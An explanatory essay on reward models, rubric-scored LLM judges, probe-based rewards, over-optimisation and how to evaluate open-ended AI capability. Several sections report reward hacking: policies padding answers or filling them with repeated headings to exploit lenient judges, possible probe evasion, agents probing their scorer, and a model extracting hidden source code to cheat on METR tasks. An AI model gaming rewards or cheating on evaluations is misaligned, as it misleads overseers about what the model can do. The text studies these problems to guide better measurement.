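The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952, links a reward model's scores to labellers' choices. It assumes that each answer has a single hidden quality, $R$, and that the odds of a labeller preferring A to B are $e^{R_A - R_B}$.

Suppose 80 of 100 labellers prefer condolence note A to note B, and 60 of 100 prefer B to note C. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and the quality gaps are the logarithms of those odds, about 1.39 and 0.41. A is about 1.79 better than C, so the model predicts that 86% of labellers will prefer A to C. If labellers split evenly between A and C, no set of scores can fit all three results, because people are judging more than one quality and the model allows only one.

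Most of the work in building a reward model is collecting the human comparisons it learns from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gain from using a reward model can be large, as it was for Yin and colleagues' chat-trained model.

Further comparisons bring smaller and smaller gains. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the most a policy can gain grows roughly as

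$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. If the data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 41%. The law fitted their experiments closely, though a large reward model supplied the preferences in place of people.

Reward models can also learn to reward the wrong features from good data. If labellers tend to prefer longer answers because they contain more useful detail, the reward model may score length itself, and the policy can then get a higher reward by padding. A confident tone can mislead the reward model in the same way. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this tendency to rely too heavily on length, formatting and labellers' biases as one reason to try a more explicit approach.

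### Rubrics scored by a judge

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for a good answer, and an *LLM judge* is a language model that decides whether an answer meets them. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric, guided by a reference answer, for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini then judged 16 answers to each question, and the researchers used its scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

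One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause harm. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A does the calculation and recommends the full 780. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but doesn't show the calculation.

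| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | No | No |
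| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Yes | No |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that handles negative weights. An answer earns the weight of each good criterion it meets, plus the size of the negative weight for each fault it avoids. The formula then divides this sum by the total size of all the weights, here 23. Answer A scores 8/23, or 0.35, and answer B scores 10/23, or 0.43.

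The answers rank in this order only if the judge is careful. Answer A shows the arithmetic but never mentions the lower dose, so it meets only half of the fourth criterion. A careless judge might give it the 3 points anyway, which would raise its score to 0.48 and lead training to favour the more dangerous answer.

In the best version Gunjal and colleagues tested, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one grade from 1 to 10 instead of adding up weights. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on a judge's grade without a rubric.

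A smaller experiment shows that the gain comes partly from using a rubric and partly from basing it on a reference answer. Training on a plain grade gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge saw a reference answer, and to 32.0% when it used a rubric written without one. With a rubric based on the reference answer, the score was 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% from rubrics written by doctors.

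In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also graded the finished models, so some of the gain could come from learning what that judge accepts. A cheap judge is tempting because every answer in training needs a grade. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $3.

### Rewards for parts of an answer

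A judge normally gives one verdict on a whole answer. If one sentence in a long reply meets a criterion, ordinary training reinforces every word equally. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, divide the reward among the tokens instead:

1. The judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. An unmet criterion earns nothing.
2. The method estimates how much each token contributed to the verdict. It does this with a gradient, which measures how small changes to the numbers representing a token would change the probability of that verdict.
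3. It converts the contributions into shares that add up to 1 and multiplies them by the criterion's weight.
4. Each token receives credit for its own reward and for the rewards of all later tokens, since early words affect what follows.

Suppose a criterion is worth 5 points and an answer has three parts with shares of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0.5, 3.5 and 1, and their credits are 5, 4.5 and 1. The last part, which came after the useful content, gets much less credit than the others.

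The judge is a frozen copy of the model before training, so developers don't have to pay for a stronger one. The method adds a backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients. The algorithm repeats this pass for every criterion the answer meets, although the paper describes it as a single pass. The method also needs access to the judge's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

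A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.2 on HealthBench before training, 39.5 after training on ordinary verdicts and 44.5 after training with Grad2Reward. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 45.5, 47.8 and 51.1. A second test judge gave lower scores but ranked the three conditions in the same order. Grad2Reward also reached the same performance in a little over half as many training steps.

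These gains show that the reward is easier to learn from, but they don't make the judge's verdicts more accurate. The gradient measures what influenced the judge, so if an authoritative phrase led the judge to accept a weak explanation, that phrase gets the credit.

### Rewards read from a model's internal features

A model's internal activity can contain information that the model doesn't reliably put into words. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used such information to reduce *hallucinations*, false claims that a model presents as fact. Working with Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, they trained *probes*, small networks that detect a property from the activity of a larger one.

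Gemini 2.5 Pro first labeled claims in Gemma's answers by checking them with web searches. Two probes trained on these labels then found factual claims and estimated whether each was false. When they flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes estimated whether the retraction or correction had solved the problem, and their output became the main part of the reward. Gemma itself scored whether the text was readable and on topic.

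The complete system cut hallucinations by 58%. This figure includes choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections and inserting it into the answer as the model wrote. Of the 58 points, 35 came from the inserted corrections making later text more accurate and 13 from fixing or retracting the flagged claims. The remaining 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, while making about as many claims overall as before.

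Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064. The probes still need Gemini's labels before training can begin, and any errors in those labels carry over to the probes. Gemini also checked the final results, so the evaluation could miss the same errors Gemini missed when labeling.

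A policy might learn to evade the probes without becoming more accurate. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma, which training couldn't change. They saw no sign of evasion but warn that longer training might produce it. The monitoring probes also missed 44% of hallucinations in the test, and the model mishandled 42% of those the probes detected.

### When the judge makes mistakes

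Mahmoud and colleagues studied how a judge's mistakes lead to reward hacking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked the verdicts.

The middle column below gives the share of all criteria that each judge wrongly marked as met before training. The last column covers only criteria that the judge started to credit during training, and gives the share of these that all three panel members rejected.

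| Judge and subject | Wrongly credited before training (%) | Newly credited but rejected by the panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 10.3 | 39 → 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8 | 63 → 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 4.8 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5 | 19–28, no upward trend |

The rise under GPT-4o-mini suggests that the model increasingly earned reward from grading mistakes. Part of the rise could have occurred without more mistakes, because a constant number makes up a larger share of new credits as real improvements run out. But the medical model's HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end.

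Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the mistakes, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as with the dosing example. In 35%, they gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% they accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. A better judge makes these mistakes less often, but a policy can still exploit the ones that remain.

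### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it is given. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers from before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. A judging panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. The rubrics may explain these changes. In a sample of them, about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that an answer avoided something undesirable. A model can score well on such a rubric by continuing to add material that sounds relevant.

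This is a fault in the proxy, but the size of the harm is less certain. The judges without rubrics were also language models, and they may have put more weight on brevity than a patient would. The link between the rubrics' contents and the decline is only a correlation.

The obvious remedy, penalising more kinds of bad answer, is difficult because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it could mislead. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria about pitfalls made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suggest that a language model struggles to predict which mistakes another model will make.

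### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

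For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL measures the distance from the starting policy, and alpha and beta depend on the reward model. If alpha is 1 and beta is 0.2, the gold score peaks when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers then makes the chosen one worse on average. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

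Random error explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy is true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then expected to be only 1 point above average in true quality, because the other point is noise. Picking answers with higher scores would still improve quality, but more slowly than the proxy score rises. Quality falls only if the proxy is wrong in a more systematic way, for example if it keeps rewarding length well after extra length stops being useful.

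Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy.

Yang and colleagues found the same curve for rubric rewards in 2026. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the trained model's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a difficult set of medical questions from a different source. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

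Claude is also an imperfect judge of quality. Consistent strictness would lower the whole curve but couldn't make it turn downwards. Claude's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the answers themselves also point to reward hacking. Late in the science run, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. All answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This raised Claude's average late score from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so the method only slows the decline.

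*STAR-GRPO* (2026) adjusts how much training relies on the judge's score. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it reports a lower score from the training judge (0.549 versus 0.564) but a higher score from an independent judge (0.317 versus 0.271), so a lower reward can accompany better work. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

A model may also try to investigate the scorer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July incident seemed mainly driven to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

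### Whether broad rewards could teach general judgement

Each of these methods makes a particular kind of task scorable, but none by itself teaches a model what to do when nobody has built a scorer. For example, a model trained on medical rubrics has practised meeting criteria that someone else chose, whereas a request to "improve this system" requires the model to choose the criteria.

A more hopeful view is that enough substitute rewards, on enough different tasks, would teach general judgement. Many rubrics reward accuracy, relevance and a clear account of the risks. The policy answers without access to the rubric, so to score well on thousands of them it has to predict what a good answer needs, a skill that should also be useful on new tasks.

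Mahmoud and colleagues provide some evidence that models learn to anticipate rubrics. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. As training with the stronger judge went on, the model's behaviour on test questions without the rubric became more like its behaviour with it. However, this includes the medical run, after which judges without rubrics preferred the original model. The trained model had apparently learned what rubrics reward, including their bias towards long and complete answers.

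There is also some evidence of transfer to other kinds of task. Gunjal and colleagues' science training beat training on a plain grade by 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test where impressing a judge with style would help little. Prasad and colleagues' model practised fixing flagged claims and then made 10% fewer false claims in ordinary answers. Models trained with Grad2Reward scored 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond, against 24.7% for models trained on ordinary verdicts, but random guessing among four options would get 25%, so this result is almost no evidence of transfer.

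Gunjal and colleagues found that one fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than rubrics written for each question, because the general criteria missed what particular questions required. Developers therefore can't get the same effect just by rewarding general virtues, though models may still learn general judgement from many specific rubrics. Yang and colleagues' results are also a warning, since their science model earned about 95% of the available reward in training while its answers to questions from another source got worse.

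All of this transfer is between tasks where a user asks a question and the model replies. None of these studies trained a model on many kinds of rubric and then gave it a long task with an unclear goal and no scorer. The hopeful view could still be right, but the evidence so far supports only modest transfer between similar tasks. Developers could more directly reward models for proposing good criteria, but they would then need a way to score those criteria.

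## Evaluating open-ended capability

Suppose developers train a model on thousands of rubrics, then give it a long task with an unclear goal. To learn whether the training helped, someone still has to judge how well the model did. Even if the task itself has no score, comparing two models means ranking their work by some standard. A benchmark can therefore measure only the part of open-ended work that someone has found a way to score.

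Tests of open-ended capability can rely more on expert judgment than training can. Training needs many thousands of grades, so each one has to be cheap, but an evaluator can pay an expert to spend two days on one piece of work.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to make its tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces, it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good.

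OpenAI recently built a benchmark for everyday tasks such as shopping and meal planning, which are hard to check with a program. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, about 100 users wrote down tasks, the personal context they would give the model, and rubrics for the results. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. That is a large improvement, but the users had to show expertise or an understanding of what a right answer looked like, so the test leaves out people who don't yet know what they want.

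### Four things to measure

"Open-ended capability" covers at least four quantities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Quantity | What the model receives | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a stated criterion | The task and the standard for success | Share of results that meet the standard |
| Success with an unstated criterion | The task alone | Share that meet the same standard |
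| Range over repeated samples | The same prompt many times | Number of acceptable results that really differ |
| Behaviour when left to choose | An environment and no assigned goal | What the model does, and what it learns |

Suppose a charity wants a better donation page. Before running a model, the staff write down that the form should work on old phones, take less than a minute to fill in, and keep the option to give in someone's memory. They give this list to the model in one run and only the prompt "Improve our donation page" in another, then score both results against the list.

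If a model succeeds on 70% of such tasks with the list and 40% without it, leaving out the list lowered its success rate by 30 percentage points. The list may contain wishes that nobody could guess, so the drop isn't necessarily the model's fault. Experienced web designers should therefore try the vague version too. In a third condition, the model could ask questions, and a staff member would answer them from the list.

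To measure range, the evaluator requests the page in eight separate sessions and counts the distinct acceptable designs. Shypula and colleagues divide that count by the total number of samples, so five distinct acceptable designs out of eight would score 0.63. This ratio depends on how many outputs it covers, and the number of working outputs varied between models, so they used the share of pairs that differ when they compared only working outputs.

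When a model chooses its own goal, there may be no right choice to score. The evaluator can still record how often the model changes goals and whether it explores first, then give it a surprise test of what it learned, as in the potion game.

### One attempt or eight

Suppose one model gives the same answer every time it attempts a given task and is right on 60% of tasks, so more attempts don't raise its score. A second model has an independent 30% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Its chance of solving a task at least once in eight attempts is $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%.

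| Model | One attempt (%) | At least once in three (%) | At least once in eight (%) | All eight right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Independent 30% chance | 30 | 66 | 94 | 0.007 |

The varied model is better for a programmer with reliable tests, who can generate eight patches and keep one that works. Someone who asks about a drug dose needs the consistent model because they will probably read only one answer, and so does an agent that pays invoices every night, because it has to be right every time.

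The varied model's advantage also depends on the user recognising the good answer. If the user picks it out only half the time when it is there, the success rate falls from 94% to 47%, below the consistent model's 60%.

Real models fall between these cases because their chance of success differs from task to task. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$, the expected share of $N$ tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts is

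$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The consistent model has a $p_i$ of 1 on some tasks and 0 on the others, while the varied model has 0.3 on all of them. A more realistic model might have a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. It also averages 30% on one attempt, but its average chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is only about 50%. For any model that averages 30% on one attempt, that eight-attempt average is between 30% and 94% if the attempts are independent.

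Some benchmarks require every attempt to succeed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's result for its new model on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always gets the same questions right, to about 91%, if every question is equally hard for it. A high score shows reliability, which is valuable when checking accounts, but doesn't show whether the model could offer five different ideas.

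### Equal conditions

An unfair comparison can make reward training look better than it is. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) argues that many reported gains from RLVR are provisional for this reason. For example, some reports give the trained model many attempts and the base model only a few.

A retest of seven trained models used the same sampling budget and scoring method for each, and averaged the results of 32 attempts per problem. Open-RS3-1.5B scored 30.9% on AIME 2024, compared with its published score of 46.7%. But of the 14 published scores checked, eight were higher than the retest and six were lower. These comparisons are with each trained model's own published score, not with its base model, so they are good evidence that scores depend on the set-up but weaker evidence that the gains from training disappear.

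A model can also raise its score by answering questions it used to leave blank. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained to reason with reinforcement learning left only 63. Accuracy on the questions both answered barely changed, from 17.4% to 17.1%. The drop in unanswered questions may not be due to reinforcement learning, since a version trained only by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples left 76. DeepSeek-R1 also left far fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3 (81 against 480), but it was more accurate on the questions both answered (34.6% against 27.5%).

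When a task is vague, the best reply can be a question such as "Which of these did you mean?" A benchmark that counts such questions as failures favours models that guess.

Memorised test questions can also inflate scores. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each maths problem and had them complete and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58% of MATH-500 problems correctly, but none from the newer AIME 2025. They take this as a sign that the older problems were in its training data. AIME's greater difficulty could explain some of the difference, but MATH-500 scores for Qwen models, including those in Yin and colleagues' transfer experiments, still warrant caution.

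### Language models as judges

A language model can grade thousands of open-ended answers. But if it also supplied the training reward, the policy may have learned only to get high scores from that model, as in Yang and colleagues' rubric experiment. A test should therefore use a judge that took no part in training, preferably from a different model family, although the two judges can still share biases.

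When a judge grades open-ended answers, the obvious biases to check for are length and style. An evaluator can add a paragraph that repeats an answer's main points and have the judge grade both versions. If the longer version regularly scores higher, the judge is rewarding length. To test for a style preference, the evaluator can rewrite a correct answer in a more confident tone or add headings without changing the content. When the judge compares two answers, swapping their order shows whether it favours the one it reads first.

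Tu and colleagues warn that small changes to the prompt, such as the order of the options or the position of an instruction, can move a judge's scores by as much as the gains that papers report. They recommend stress-testing the judge by having it grade the same outputs with several prompts. If one model leads by 4 points with the original prompt, but the lead ranges from −1 to 7 with other wordings, the ranking is unreliable. Even a stable lead may reflect bias, because a judge that gives higher scores to long answers will probably do so under every wording, and only comparison with human grades can reveal this.

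Model judges may also be weakest on the tasks where they are most needed. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), included a task in which models scored philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

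### Code that passes its tests

Software projects are a good setting for comparing automatic scores with expert opinion because they already use both. Contributors submit *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the code, and maintainers decide whether to merge them.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 pull requests that METR staff reviewed was ready to merge. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the contrast is based on very few cases. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours.

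A larger comparison followed in March 2026. Four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with automatic tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. Even after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were, METR (2026) found that they would have rejected roughly half of the model-written changes that passed the tests.

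The adjustment is necessary because maintainers disagree about which changes to accept. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. The adjustment divides a model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model whose changes they accept 34% of the time scores 50%. The automatic scores were about 35 points above the maintainers' acceptance rate before the adjustment and 24 points above it afterwards.

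Some rejected code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Other code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These conventions are an example of an unstated criterion, since a bug report seldom explains them.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises after review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may have changed since.

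Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request often check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that also works. Such rejections were rare in METR's sample, where maintainers would have accepted a change that failed the tests on only one of the 27 issues they checked.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of ability. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, studied 9,799 human-reviewed pull requests written by agents, hypothesizing that the final decision alone doesn't reliably show ability. A maintainer might reject good code because somebody else has already fixed the bug.

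### Expert review of research

No automatic test can establish whether a research paper is worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' own authors, who knew the questions best, grade the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agents couldn't find the answers online because the findings weren't public.

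Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. Claude had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments, and web access.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They handled the engineering themselves, except for a bug in the harness that the researchers fixed. Both original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, but rejected both papers. They gave the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

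Poor research decisions caused most of the agents' problems. The agents began with sensible ideas, then abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Neither agent spent half its budget for model use.

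Feedback was not enough to fix the agents' papers. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults the experts later found. The agents needed to change the experiments, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. This was partly because the AI reviews listed serious faults beside trivial ones. Both agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts.

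The agents had the conference's review template, so they knew the criterion, but they still had to judge what would satisfy it. Telling a model that its work must be original and well supported is much less helpful than telling it that a web form must take less than a minute.

The evaluation covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have favoured their own approach after working on it for months. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor match between model and harness probably doesn't explain them. They plan to test newer models.

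Blind peer review would hide from the graders who wrote the paper, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones. If each of ten poor papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets in.

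Evidence from newer models is less detailed but supports the same conclusion. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. This pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close they came, and a model can be very helpful without meeting the standard.

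OpenAI's GDPval tests models on professional work in fields such as finance, government and sales. On GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects, IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor while writing 22% fewer tokens. Both the test and the models are OpenAI's. The gain also doesn't show how much of the work was good enough to use, because the score could have risen from 20% to 26.2% or from 90% to 96.2%.

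### How scoring rules change the headline

METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person takes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

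| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

All three estimates come from the same runs of the same model, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is METR's usual method, and it suits someone who needs work done within the rules. It may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and it could bias the result upwards if the model cheats most on tasks it can't do.

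Missing results can also make scores hard to compare. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks where a fallback model was used. Suppose Fable averaged 60% on the 113. Counting the other nine as zero would lower its average to 55.6%, and counting the fallback model's work might raise or lower it. Readers can't tell from the 5.5-point lead alone how much it depends on the way those nine tasks are counted.

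### From high scores to open-ended competence

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" both FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard maths problems, and ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it scores close to the maximum. Saturating a benchmark shows that a model can do those tasks under those conditions, but not that it can do open-ended work, because a benchmark includes only tasks that can be scored. Hong's results are a counterexample to inferring open-ended ability from benchmark scores, since the six models that missed the employee standard included the top two on Epoch's index of benchmark performance.

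Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. He is a commentator making a case, and tasks inside a company may differ from METR's in many ways besides scoring.

High benchmark scores are still some evidence of open-ended capability. The improvement on OpenAI's everyday tasks suggests that models have become better at messy requests as well as competition problems. The reading, planning and error-checking that benchmarks require are probably of some use elsewhere. But a score of 98% on one kind of task doesn't measure how much of that skill carries over, so open-ended capability has to be tested directly.

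### From a failed vague prompt to lack of ability

When a model fails at an open-ended task such as "improve this system", it may lack the skill, misunderstand what the user wanted, or stop before trying a better approach. The harness may also cause the failure, since a harness with better memory greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

If a model succeeds once the criterion is added to the prompt, it had the skill but hadn't inferred the aim. The next thing to try is a hint about the method, as with the maths problems. If the model still fails with the criterion, the hint, better memory and several attempts, a missing skill is the most likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues' agents already had a criterion, feedback and plenty of time, so their failures are better evidence of a real limitation than a failure on a one-line request.

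Twenty failed attempts don't prove that a model lacks an ability, since a model with a 5% success rate will fail all twenty about 36% of the time. Failure on a vague prompt still matters even if the model has the ability, because many users write vague prompts.

### A protocol for evaluators

An evaluator could combine these checks as follows:

1. Decide whether to compare the model with people, with another model, or with the same model before reward training. Give all of them the same time, tools and number of attempts.
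2. Use new tasks from people who need the work done. Have them write their criteria before they see any results.
3. Run each task with the criteria, without them, and with a chance to ask questions. Use a new session each time.
4. Take at least eight samples per prompt. Report success on one attempt, at least once in eight and on all eight, and count the acceptable results that differ.
5. Add a session with no assigned goal. Record what the model chooses to do, then test what it learned.
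6. Have experts grade a random share of the results without knowing who produced them. If a language model grades the rest, report how often it agrees with the experts and how much its scores move when the wording, order or length changes.
7. Before testing, decide how to count cheating, refusals, clarifying questions and missing results. Publish the scores under the main alternatives too.
8. Repeat failed tasks with a hint or a better harness before concluding that the model can't do them.

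With 20 tasks, eight samples and three versions of the prompt, each model produces 480 results. An expert who spends half an hour on each would need 240 hours to grade them all, or 24 hours to grade a random tenth. Twenty tasks are also too few to detect small differences, since a model with a true success rate of 60% could easily score from 40% to 80% with one attempt at each task.
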